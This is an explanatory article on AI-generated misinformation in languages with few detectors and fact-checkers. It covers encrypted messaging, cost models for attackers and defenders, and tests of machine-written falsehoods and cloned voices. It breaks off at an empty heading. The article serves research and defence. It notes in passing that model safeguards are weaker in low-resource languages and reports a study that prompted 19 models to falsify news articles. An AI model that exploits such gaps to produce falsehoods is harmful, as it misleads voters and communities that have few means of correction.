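# AI-generated misinformation in languages with few detectors and fact-checkers

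## Low-resource languages, closed messaging and the usual defences against falsehoods

Generative AI can now cheaply produce false or misleading text, audio, images and video in a great many languages, but the people and programs that catch falsehoods work well in far fewer. In *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, Erdocia and Walsh (2026) call this difference a "structural protection gap". They argue that falsehoods can circulate longest before being corrected in the languages with the least moderation and fact-checking. It is harder to establish whether the gap favours people who spread falsehoods, and by how much, because a rumour can spread well in a small language for reasons unrelated to AI, and the same software can help the people who check it.

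Researchers often sort falsehoods by intent. *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), uses *misinformation* for false content shared without meaning harm and *disinformation* for false content shared to cause it. The distinction matters to a regulator but is of little use to someone looking at a forwarded message, which carries no record of its author's motives. A rumour that starts as a deliberate lie may also spread mostly through people who believe it. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) uses *misinformation* for anything false or misleading, whatever the intent, which is more convenient for most practical purposes.

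### Machine-made and false are different things

AI-generated content is anything that generative software made or substantially altered, such as a cloned voice or an invented photograph. A *deepfake*, the best-known sort, is a video in which machine learning has produced or blended human faces and bodies. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan (2019) coined *cheap fake* for deceptive audio and video made by cheaper and simpler means. They argued that successful deception had never needed machine learning. *Cheapfake* now also covers forged news graphics and old videos with false captions.

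Whether a machine made a suspicious item is therefore a separate question from whether its claim is false. Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends* reviews the falsehoods that fact-checkers debunked around Bangladesh's election of February 2026. One was a four-year-old video that people shared as footage of an attack on a polling station in Cumilla. A program that looks for traces of AI could correctly find none in the video, but that would not show that the claim about it was false.

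AI-generated material that is meant to be true is just as ordinary as false material made without AI. The Reuters Institute's *These pioneers are working to keep their countries' languages alive* describes two tools that produce it. Factivo, built by the Indian news site Scroll.in, turns a news article into a video within minutes. Akili, an app that the West African outlet Tama Media is testing, uses AI to check a claim and then speaks the answer. Material meant to be true may still contain errors, and the head of Scroll.in's AI lab also describes testing a writing tool that made up cricketers. Some items are both AI-generated and false. Raso documents an AI-generated video in which an independent candidate in the Narayanganj-2 constituency seemed to withdraw from the race.

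People use the word *detector* for two kinds of program, which causes a good deal of confusion. Synthetic speech detectors estimate how a recording was made, while false claim detectors estimate whether the claims in it are wrong. Provenance marks, which are signed or hidden records of how someone made a file, are evidence only of the file's origin, not of whether its content is true.

### What makes a language low-resource

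A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data for training AI systems. Labelled data are examples that a person has already sorted, such as news items marked true or false. Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, ranked languages in six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each has, and later researchers often use their ranking. The term is used loosely, though. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found "low-resource" or a similar term attached to 1,073 languages in the titles and abstracts of computational-linguistics papers. These languages range from a few hundred speakers to over a billion.

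Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, finds it absurd to call a language low-resourced when millions of people speak it. He argues that the material exists and that researchers should stop complaining and collect it. This seems to overlook the need for someone to fund the work. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers and found that "low-resource" referred to much besides data, including money and politics, trained linguists and engineers, access to devices, and whether speakers have any say in what gets built. Quechua has millions of speakers but still lacks the resources for a good language system. Amharic has been short of annotated data, computing power and expert researchers all at once.

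Speaker numbers do predict resources to some extent. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts that exist for each. Nearly 74% scored below 10. The rank correlation between score and number of speakers was 0.456, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Basque and Welsh, with few speakers and energetic institutions, score far above what their size would suggest. Malay scores only 24, although the index credits it with roughly 250 million speakers, but part of that shortage is an accident of filing, because researchers label most of the relevant data as Indonesian. The index also counts whether a resource exists and ignores how good it is, so it probably flatters the smaller languages. By a different measure, *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) puts about 2,000 languages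 in a group that people use vigorously in daily life and hardly at all online. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI that writes text.)

Recorded speech can be scarcer than text. The project behind *The African Languages Lab* (2025) gathered material in 40 African languages, including about 1.5 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of written Hausa, but it had little or no audio for Kanuri, Kikongo or Rundi. This matters because many rumours are spoken. A Malian editorial adviser to Akili told the Reuters Institute that most conversations in Mali take place through WhatsApp voice messages. In Paraguay, journalists at the news outlet El Surti are still collecting the recordings a chatbot would need to recognise spoken Guaraní, a language with almost 12 million speakers.

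Bangladesh has both ends of the scale. About 98% of its 170 million people speak Bengali as a first language, according to *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026). Nine fact-checking organisations supplied the reports in Raso's review. *Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages* (Wang, Zhang and Rajtmajer, 2024) lists several public datasets for training programs to recognise false news in Bengali, the largest with 49,977 items. It still classes Bengali as low-resource, along with Danish and Dutch, because its definition covers all but seven languages.

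Khumi, a language of the Chittagong Hill Tracts in south-eastern Bangladesh, has almost none of this. Rashid places the great majority of the country's forty or so minority languages in the bottom two of Joshi and colleagues' six classes. These languages lack even basic labelled datasets, and many have no standard spelling. Rashid's team recorded and transcribed about 107 hours of speech across 42 language varieties, an average of about two and a half hours each, and much of it is single words and prompted sentences. Bangladesh's fact-checkers publish mainly in Bengali and English, and would very probably never come across a rumour in spoken Khumi.

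### One voice note on an open platform

Suppose that two days before a vote, someone posts a recording on a public Facebook page. The speaker claims to work for the election commission and falsely says that the polling stations in one town have moved. On an open platform, several defences can act on the recording, and each depends to some degree on the one before.

Automatic flagging comes first. Software transcribes the speech and compares it with claims that fact-checkers have already checked, which is called claim matching. Detectors may also score the transcript for false claims and the voice for signs of synthetic speech. If no program can transcribe the language, software can analyse only the voice, and that analysis cannot show whether the polling stations have moved.

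A person then has to check the claim. Dhaka Tribune's *Reliable Brokers* describes how two Bangladeshi organisations do this. Staff at Rumor Scanner monitor Facebook, YouTube and X and take tips from the public, including by WhatsApp. They decide whether they can cover a claim, research it, and try to reach the people concerned by phone or email. FactWatch also weighs how much harm a story could do and how widely people believe it. A fact-checker could check the polling-station recording by ringing the election office, which might take ten minutes, but someone must first notice the recording and understand it, and there is usually a queue of other claims. Shahi and Hale found that fact-checkers in India in 2021 generally needed a couple of days to debunk a new claim and tell the people who had asked about it, by which time the vote in the example would be over.

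Once the fact-checkers reach a verdict, they publish a correction. It helps most if it reaches the people who heard the recording, in a language and form they use. A written article in Bengali may do little for someone who heard the rumour in Khumi. The platform can also act on the verdict by attaching a warning label to the post or showing it to fewer people. Platforms employ far fewer moderators for most languages than for English, so they may act late or not at all.

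### The same voice note in an encrypted group

If the recording is shared in a WhatsApp group, end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading it. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the phones of the people in the chat hold the keys to unscramble it. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) points out that an operator that cannot see the content has trouble both finding misinformation and labelling it. WhatsApp's servers cannot flag the recording automatically or apply any label that depends on knowing what it contains. A group chat also has no ranked feed in which to push the recording down. Fact-checkers cannot search the group, so they can check the claim only if someone brings it to them.

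Encryption prevents the server from reading messages in any language, whether English or Khumi. How well the remaining defences work, however, depends on the language.

User reports are one defence against falsehoods in encrypted messaging. *Outside Looking In* (2022), an assessment of proposals for moderating encrypted services, finds that user reports and the analysis of metadata (facts about a message other than its content) can work without breaking the encryption. The server learns nothing new until someone in the conversation files a report, as the review *SoK* (2023) explains. Some designs add a cryptographic check, called message franking, which prevents users from framing others with forged messages. According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, a report sends the company the last five messages from the reported person or group, with the account or group ID, the time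 and the type of message. Reporting a group also removes the user from it, which probably discourages people from reporting groups their neighbours belong to. Whoever reviews the report still has to understand the recording.

Counting forwards requires no knowledge of a message's language. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message contains a hidden counter that goes up when a user forwards it. The counter does not record who wrote or sent the message. Past a certain count, the app displays a double arrow, and early in the Covid-19 pandemic WhatsApp announced that users could forward such messages to only one chat at a time. The arrow shows listeners that a recording has been forwarded many times, but the same can be true of a popular joke or a genuine flood warning. Someone who saves the file and sends it afresh presumably starts a new count.

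Group administrators hear the same messages as other members, understand the language, and can delete a message or remove the person who sent it. But they may know no more than anyone else in the group about whether the polling stations have really moved.

The remaining defence is the tipline, a chat number to which people forward suspicious messages for a fact-checker to examine. Because users forward the messages themselves, the encryption stays intact. If fact-checkers have already dealt with the claim, software can send their answer at once; otherwise the message waits for a person. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, compared messages sent to a tipline during India's 2019 election with those circulating in large public WhatsApp groups. The tipline covered the most popular content well, and often received it before it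 appeared in those groups. The result is encouraging, but it concerns content popular enough to reach public groups, and a rumour confined to a few villages might never reach them.

Shahi and Hale's data from 2021 are less encouraging. Six Indian organisations ran tiplines during elections in four states and one territory. The cleaned data contained 580 claims from 451 users in English, Hindi and Telugu, the only languages with more than 100 checked tips each. Bengali and Tamil, the main languages of two of the states then voting, fell short of that number, although this may partly reflect which organisations chose to share their records. About 66% of tips were out of scope or held too little information for a verdict. The study excluded audio, images and video, so it cannot show how well a tipline would have handled voice notes.

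Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, found that falsehoods kept circulating in public WhatsApp groups in Brazil and India after fact-checkers had debunked them. They proposed that the app automatically compare images on the phone with digital fingerprints of known fakes, so that the server would not need to read anything. This would help only after someone had checked the item, which is the step missing in Khumi.

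### How to read a detector's score

A busy tipline needs software to sort incoming messages, and researchers use a few measures to evaluate it. In a hypothetical example, a tipline receives 1,000 messages, each containing one claim, and 50 of the claims are false. Software that detects false claims flags some of the messages for a person to check.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
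|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Claim is true | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all messages that are false, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. *Recall* is the share of false messages that the detector catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of true messages that it wrongly flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are false, here 40 of 135, or about 30%, so the checkers spend most of their time on true ones.

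Accuracy alone doesn't show this. The detector classifies 895 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would classify 950 correctly. Many researchers therefore report *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. In the table, F1 is about 43 (out of 100) for the false claims and 94 for the true ones, so macro-F1 is about 69, compared with about 49 for the program that flags nothing.

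All of these figures except recall and the false positive rate change with the base rate. With 500 false claims and 500 true ones, a balance common in test sets, the same detector's precision rises to 89% and its macro-F1 to 85. The same arithmetic applies to detectors of AI-generated speech, where a false positive is a real person's voice labelled synthetic.

Nobody knows precisely how common falsehoods are in private chats. Shahi and Hale cite an estimate that up to 13% of the images in large public WhatsApp groups during India's 2019 election were false or misleading. At that rate, slightly more than half of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct.

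## The theoretical case that attackers gain more than defenders

The idea that generative AI favours people who spread falsehoods in smaller languages is mainly an argument about costs. Call anyone who spreads falsehoods on purpose an attacker, and anyone who pays to catch them a defender, whether that is a platform, a fact-checking organisation or a charity that funds one. The argument has four premises:

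1. Once a model can write a language, an attacker can add that language to a campaign for very little.
2. A defender has to pay a fixed cost for each language, in data, staff and local knowledge, before checking a single message.
3. Platforms and funders pay that cost only where they expect to get more back, so small languages stay undefended.
4. Slow checks miss most of the audience, and checks are slowest where nobody has paid to prepare for them.

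All of this is plausible, but each premise needs qualifying, and in the very smallest languages the first is probably false.

### What a language costs each side

Researchers have studied attackers' costs more carefully than defenders'. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) compared paying people to write short social media posts with paying people to review posts written by a language model. If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w/L*. Musser used reported wages and quotas at Russian propaganda outfits to estimate this cost at $0.06 to $1.91, with an average of $0.44. If a reviewer checks posts α times as fast as a writer produces them, and a share *p* of the model's posts are usable, each usable post costs *w/(αLp)*, ignoring the small cost of running the model. The model therefore saves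 money whenever α is greater than 1/*p*. For example, if a reviewer works four times as fast as a writer, the model saves money when more than a quarter of its posts are usable.

Musser's overall estimates were similar, with a model paying for itself once roughly 25% of its output is usable and a very reliable one cutting the cost of producing content by up to 70%. Even then, the reviewer has to be able to read the language. The cost of adding a language drops to almost nothing only if the attacker posts the output unread, which Musser thought workable mainly for campaigns meant to distract people.

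A simple model can put attacker and defender side by side. All the values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of people who use the language on a platform | varies |
| *A* | Attacker's cost of adding the language to a yearly campaign | $500 |
| *g* | Attacker's gain per user of the language | $0.01 |
| *F* | Defender's fixed yearly cost of covering the language | $400,000 |
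| *v* | Defender's yearly running cost per user | $0.10 |
| *b* | Defender's yearly benefit per user, if every check were immediate | $0.50 |

The attacker gains by adding the language when *gN* is greater than *A*, which in this example takes more than 50,000 users. The defender gains when *bN* is greater than *F* + *vN*, which takes more than a million. A language between those two sizes is worth attacking but not worth defending. In a language with 300,000 users, the attacker spends $500 and gains $3,000. The defender would have to spend $430,000 to gain $150,000, so it does nothing.

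Suppose that before generative AI the attacker had to hire a writer, and adding the language cost $5,000. The same campaign would have lost $2,000, so the attacker would not have targeted the language. AI can also make the defender's data and software cheaper. If it halved *F* to $200,000, languages with between 500,000 and a million users would become worth defending. The language with 300,000 users would still not be worth defending, and *F* would have to fall to $20,000 to close the gap completely.

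The defender may also benefit much less than the users do. If good coverage were worth $3 a year to each of the 300,000 users, its total value would be $900,000, over twice its cost, but a platform would still lose money by providing it. Cheaper tools might not change this. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) shows in a formal model that a platform funded by subscriptions gains from better moderation technology, but one funded by advertising does not necessarily gain.

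Public evidence about platforms' spending only partly fits the model. Platformer's *The tier list* describes internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. At the end of 2019 the company sorted countries into tiers for election protection. Brazil, India and the United States got "war rooms" that monitored the network continuously. In most other countries, Facebook would review election material only if a moderator escalated it. Even after the company made a country a priority, it typically needed a year to build programs that recognise hate speech there and to improve enforcement, so a defender cannot wait until a month before a vote to pay for protection. But employees who studied anti-Muslim content in India, a top-tier country, complained that they had no such programs for Hindi or Bengali, which both have enormous numbers of speakers. Either Facebook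 expected little benefit per user, or it wasn't weighing costs and benefits in the way the model assumes.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) also found that some widely spoken languages had too few moderators, though they studied hate speech rather than falsehoods. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, mainly in eight major languages. The researchers then simulated how much exposure to hate Twitter's reported moderators could have prevented with the help of ranking software. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. At reported staffing levels, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated. The researchers blame how resources were allocated, not the limits of the technology. In practice,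 though, Twitter had left about 80% of the hateful tweets online five months later, and the researchers found no clear difference in removal between languages.

Small African languages probably fare worse, but the evidence is thinner. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) retells the account of an Amharic-speaking TikTok moderator in Kenya who had to judge videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up unless the pictures looked wrong or many people had reported it. Chamisa, who runs a company that makes moderation tools for African languages, also cites a comparison of language models in which only four African languages got consistent treatment. TikTok declined to say which African languages its own tools cover, so inferring what platforms moderate from what models can do is partly guesswork.

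### The cost of delay

If the rate at which people view a falsehood halves every *h* hours, the share of all views that happen before a check at *t* hours is 1 − 2^(−*t/h*). With a half-life of 12 hours, about 3% of views happen in the first half hour, 75% in the first 24 hours, and about 98% in the first three days. Indian fact-checkers generally needed a couple of days in 2021, by which time about 94% of the views would have happened.

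The result depends heavily on a post's half-life. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) quote estimates of 105 minutes for Facebook and 8.8 days for YouTube. Their list does not include WhatsApp.

| Time until the check | Half-life 105 minutes (Facebook) | Half-life 12 hours (invented) | Half-life 8.8 days (YouTube) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 18% | 3% | 0.2% |
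| 24 hours | over 99.9% | 75% | 8% |
| 3 days | over 99.9% | 98% | 21% |

In the cost model, delay reduces *b* because a check can protect only people who haven't yet seen the falsehood. With the 12-hour half-life and a 24-hour delay, the invented benefit of $0.50 per user falls to $0.125, only slightly more than the running cost of $0.10. The language would then need 16 million users to be worth defending. A funder who expects checks to be slow may reasonably decide not to fund any.

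Delays are long even on X, where volunteers can see every public post and write corrections called Community Notes. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, and other users took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict on whether it was helpful. Nearly 88% of notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after a post had received roughly 80% of its engagement. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), notes that arrived more than 47 hours after a post even seemed to increase the growth in its views by 13.6%, perhaps by drawing attention to a post people had forgotten.

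The halving calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats a falsehood as a single post. Schneider and Rizoiu's model follows posts that prompt other posts. If each post directly prompts 0.9 more on average, a single falsehood leads to ten posts in all, counting itself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). If moderators remove every post, but only after it has prompted 75% of the posts it would have prompted, each leads to 0.675 more and the total falls to about three. Late removal can therefore still greatly reduce the spread of the most viral material. However, Truong, Kim and colleagues simulated the removal of illegal content in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), and removal had a negligible effect once the delay passed a couple of weeks. In encrypted groups, moderators cannot find the copies at all.

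Old falsehoods also come back. Reis and colleagues counted shares of debunked images in public WhatsApp groups and found that 40.7% of the shares in Brazil and 82.2% in India came after the debunking. Without one image that people shared more than 1,000 times, the figure for India was 71.7%. Fact-checkers tend to pick popular images, so these probably circulated for longer than most. Still, a curve that halves every 12 hours is a poor fit for how people shared them. A fact-check that took three days would have been in time for many of these shares if someone had been able to show it to the people sharing the images.

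### Whether anyone sees the falsehood, or believes it

The cost model assumes that a falsehood will find an audience once it is written. Kapoor and Narayanan dispute this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, arguing that distribution is the bottleneck and that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce but not to distribute. They also estimate that making each deceptive item in their collection without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. If they are right, *A* was already low before AI, and *g* is tiny for most attackers because hardly anyone sees what they make.

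Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that the falsehoods people do see rarely change how they vote. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay also argue that people who consume misinformation mostly seek it out, so extra supply matters only where demand is unmet. Cheapfakes already meet much of that demand, because a crude fake that supports the right story is good enough. They concede in a footnote that propagandists may abandon cheapfakes once they can make a convincing deepfake in minutes. AI-made falsehoods could then become common without misleading more people than before.

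These objections are serious, and probably decisive for a foreign operation that posts to strangers, but they are weaker for private groups. A forwarded voice note costs nothing to distribute and comes from a cousin or a neighbour, and Simon and Altay themselves hold that trust in the source matters more than the quality of the content. Parties in Ghana and Nigeria already campaign through WhatsApp, according to research cited in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). Such a party has already paid for distribution, so it gains from cheaper production. An outsider still needs people who know the place and can get into the groups, and AI does little to replace them. But a trusted cousin can just as easily forward a cheapfake, so private groups may help spread falsehoods of any kind, whether or not AI adds much.

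The experiments on persuasion also measure mostly political attitudes and votes. A false recording about moved polling stations can keep people from voting without changing their politics, by sending them to the wrong building or persuading them that the trip is too long. An experiment in Brazil suggests that misinformation can affect what people believe is accurate without changing their political attitudes. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that making images, audio and video harder to open on WhatsApp reduced people's exposure to misinformation and affected heavy users' beliefs about what was accurate, but did not shift important political attitudes.

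It is hard to say how far evidence from well-served countries applies elsewhere. Much of the persuasion research that Simon and Altay cite comes from the United States, where voters already receive more political messages than they can absorb. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic systems, and accept that AI content could matter more in "data voids", subjects or places where few messages circulate. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise say their argument about demand may apply best to polarised, close races between parties with similar means of reaching voters. A language with one radio programme and no news site could well be a data void, though its speakers may not be short of information, since many also follow the news in a bigger language.

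Low internet access limits the attacker's reach as well. Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used source of news in a recent survey of 38 African countries. They point out that a rumour that starts online can still reach people who are offline by radio and word of mouth, while the online correction may not reach them.

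### Poor data weakens attackers too

Producing misinformation cheaply requires a model that can write the language reliably, and many languages have none. Schroeder and colleagues describe a "double asymmetry" in African languages. A shortage of data weakens the models, which may hold back fully automated campaigns because factual and cultural mistakes make invented personas easier to spot. The shortage also weakens automated moderation, fact-checking and the detection of coordinated accounts. They conclude that a lack of data should not be seen simply as protection.

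By Musser's inequality, if only one in ten of a model's posts is usable, a reviewer has to work more than ten times as fast as a writer before the model saves any money, which is beyond the range Musser considered. The attacker would do better to write posts by hand, which costs about 44 cents each at the Russian wages Musser used. A bad model therefore takes away the attacker's new saving but leaves a method that was already cheap.

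Attackers can also work around a weak model by mixing languages, translating into a dominant regional or colonial language, relying on images and video, or working with local people, according to Schroeder and colleagues. They expect campaigns in the near future to use AI for volume and translation, and people for the local language, accounts and credibility. Attackers would then also need resources for each language, but probably far fewer than defenders, because attackers choose the message and need only one version that works, while defenders have to understand whatever arrives.

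Schroeder and colleagues forecast risks, using Mali and Ethiopia as examples, but do not measure how much the lack of data hinders attackers or defenders. They also find no clear evidence that anyone yet runs fully autonomous campaigns at scale. If their reasoning is right, AI should help attackers most in languages with a moderate amount of data, which models write well enough to be useful but platforms do not yet find worth defending. Hausa may be one, since it has a fair amount of written text and Chamisa still lists it among the languages with gaps in moderation. AI probably helps attackers very little so far in a language with as little data as Khumi.

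### Four predictions

If the argument is right, the evidence should show the following:

1. Detectors do worse in low-resource languages than in English. This should be true both of detectors that look for AI-made material and of detectors that look for false claims. It is the easiest prediction to confirm and settles the least, because attackers may not be taking advantage of the weakness.
2. AI-made falsehoods are common in these languages. If production was never the obstacle, cheapfakes should still far outnumber them. A growing share of AI-made items would support the argument only weakly, since propagandists may just be swapping one kind of fake for another, as Simon and Altay expect.
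3. AI-made falsehoods spread further there than other falsehoods do. This is the hardest prediction for the argument to pass, and Kapoor and Narayanan's account of demand gives no reason to expect it.
4. Defences that need no work per language do best. Limits on forwarding, and automatic matching of images with known fakes, have a fixed cost per language close to zero, so the number of speakers hardly matters. If local fact-checkers and tiplines turn out to do better, knowledge of the language is worth its price, and the difficulty is finding someone to pay for it.

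## Laboratory tests of how well AI produces falsehoods in smaller languages

The cost argument depends on how much of a model's output an attacker could use. Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues (2026), in *BLUFF*, tested this on a large scale, although their aim was to build training data for detectors. They gave 19 language models real news articles and asked for either an honestly edited version or a falsified one, with a matching translation and social media posts. The outputs covered 71 languages, with translations both from and into English. Software and other AI models then filtered the results, and 78,443 of 181,966 outputs (43.1%) passed.

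If 43.1% of a model's posts were usable, then by Musser's inequality the model would save money once a reviewer could check posts about 2.3 times as fast as a person could write them, which is an easy condition to meet. But the filter measured more than fluency. Each model had to complete eight or ten steps in a single reply and enter the results in a strict format. More than half of all outputs failed the first check, which covered severe mistranslation, broken formatting and unfinished steps. An attacker could still copy a good article out of a reply that was too badly formatted to use in a dataset.

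Of the 87,211 outputs that passed the first check, 89.9% also passed the quality scoring. The pass rate was 95.6% for true items and 84.3% for false ones. False items scored lowest on translation, but 97.7% of them met the standard for fluency. The graders were AI models voting by majority, and they may be poor judges of languages that AI models write badly.

The models also varied widely around the average. Between 86 and 87% of outputs from the GPT-4.1 variants were kept, while 99.8% of those from Llama 4 Scout, an open model, were discarded. An attacker would presumably use a better model, and if 86% of its outputs are usable, a reviewer needs to work only about 1.2 times as fast as a writer to produce as many texts. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 are much stronger, so failures are probably rarer now. Models' safeguards have also been less reliable in low-resource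 languages, because developers build them mainly in English and a few other well-resourced languages. The pooled figures don't show how well a model does in any one small language, and the test leaves out thousands of languages as small as Khumi.

### Whether readers notice

Native speakers are better judges of a text than software is. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 of them to judge about 9,000 examples in nine languages, with machine text from 11 models. In most of the tests, the annotator saw two texts on the same subject and had to pick the one that a person wrote, so guessing would score 50%. The average was 87.6%. These are some of the results:

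| Type of text | Annotators | Examples | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian news | 1 | 300 | 100% |
| Chinese questions and answers (GPT-4o) | 5 | 428 | 99.6% |
| Japanese news | 2 | 300 | 86.4% |
| Hindi news | 1 | 600 | 85.2% |
| Vietnamese news | 1 | 600 | 80.3% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | 2 | 300 | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | 1 | 600 | 50.7% |
| Arabic dialect tweets | 1 | 900 | 50.1% |

How well people detect machine-written text seems to depend at least as much on the type of text as on the language. Annotators found it fairly easy to identify machine-written news in Vietnamese, but impossible to identify machine-written Wikipedia articles in the same language. Most of the tests had only one or two annotators, so a low score may also reflect one person's lack of skill. Still, two native speakers detected machine-written Kazakh four times in five, although *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*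 (2026) concludes that today's programs cannot do so reliably.

The Arabic tweets are the study's closest equivalent to forwarded messages. They were short and in dialect, and the annotator saw them one at a time, without a human-written version for comparison. The annotator recognised only 14.7% of GPT-4o's tweets as machine-made in the Levantine dialect and 26.7% in the Gulf dialect. Scores for Arabic news, which was shown in pairs, were 92.7% and 100%. People on WhatsApp never get a human-written version to compare, so the paired tests probably overstate how well they would spot AI-written messages.

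The figures in the table may also overstate how well ordinary readers can identify machine-written text. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so they chose annotators who all had experience with language technology and machine-written text. Ordinary readers may do far worse. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a Japanese web survey in which participants correctly identified human writing only 31.5% of the time, mostly mistaking it for a machine's. The survey used different texts and a different task, so its result is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

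The annotators' clues suggest that models still use fewer names, dates, figures and places than human writers, and show fewer signs of local culture and religion. When the researchers explained these differences to the models, the new texts fully or partly closed the gap in over half of the cases, but cultural nuance remained difficult. This fits Schroeder and colleagues' expectation that campaigns will still need local people.

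There seems to be no comparable reading test for Bengali, Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. Sani, Soy and colleagues (2025), in *Who Wrote This?*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash write Hausa news articles from the headlines of real ones. Those articles could be used in such a test, but the researchers used them to train and test programs rather than to test human readers.

### Voices and faces

Research on cloned voices is even more concentrated on English. The largest listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game. Players heard one English clip at a time, from a real speaker or one of 138 speech systems, and decided whether it was real. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9% in a similar 2021 study, but their accuracy on real speech was 64.1%, down from 72.7%.

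Listeners wrongly called 35.9% of the genuine clips fake. If 5% of the voice notes in a group were synthetic and its members judged them as well as these players did, only about 9% of the recordings they called fake would be fake. The players were volunteers who learned the right answer after each round, and the game deliberately showed them more of the difficult fakes, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people would do with real messages. Players were 61.3% accurate on clips from commercial systems, which anyone can pay to use.

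Native English speakers had no significant advantage over other players. This may be because people listen for odd sounds more than for odd language, in which case the results might apply to any language that the software produces equally well. A small Czech experiment offers some support for this. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners caught 94% of fully synthetic English sentences from YourTTS, an older system, and 84% of the Czech ones. With ElevenLabs, a newer commercial system, they caught 65% in English and 63% in Czech, the language they use in their casework. Two examiners are a very small sample, and Czech has far more recordings available than most languages. But these professionals missed over a third of the ElevenLabs clones in their own working language, so a listener with a cheap phone seems unlikely to do much better.

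Researchers have measured the quality of synthetic Bengali speech, but apparently not whether it deceives listeners. In *BanglaFake*, Fahad, Asif and Sikder (2025) asked 30 native speakers to rate such speech. It scored 3.40 for naturalness and 4.01 for intelligibility, on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 5, so it was easy to understand but somewhat unnatural. That may be good enough for a short recording of a stranger spreading a rumour about polling stations, but less convincing as an imitation of a politician whose voice everybody knows. Nobody seems to have tested either case, or to have run a listening test on cloned voices in Hindi, Swahili, Hausa or Amharic.

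Tests with video are small but cover more languages. *Tell me Habibi, is it Real or Fake?* (2025) showed 19 viewers, 15 of them native Arabic speakers, real and altered videos in which people switched between Arabic and English. The viewers were right 60% of the time. When the altered word was English, 85% of them missed the fake. The researchers attributed this to better voice cloning in English and to the natural change in a speaker's tone when switching languages. People in much of South Asia and Africa often mix English into their speech, so the problem may be common.

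*BabelFake* (2026) is a multilingual collection of altered videos, and fluent speakers judged how real they looked. How often a fake fooled them depended mostly on the tool used to make it. Viewers took 50% of the fakes from the two best face-swapping tools for real, but only 10.9% of those from the weakest tool. They recognised 87.6% of the genuine videos as real, so they were not especially suspicious, unlike the players of the listening game. Some of the fakes changed only the picture and kept the original sound. With the lip-syncing tool LatentSync, this raised the share that fooled viewers from 27% to 67%, which suggests that the synthetic voice had helped viewers spot many of the fakes.

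If that is right, poor speech synthesis still offers some protection in languages with few recordings. It would protect people only from videos that need a voice, and only until the voices improved. There seems to be no published test in which Bengali viewers watched anything like the fake withdrawal video from Narayanganj that Raso documents.

### Whether AI-written messages persuade

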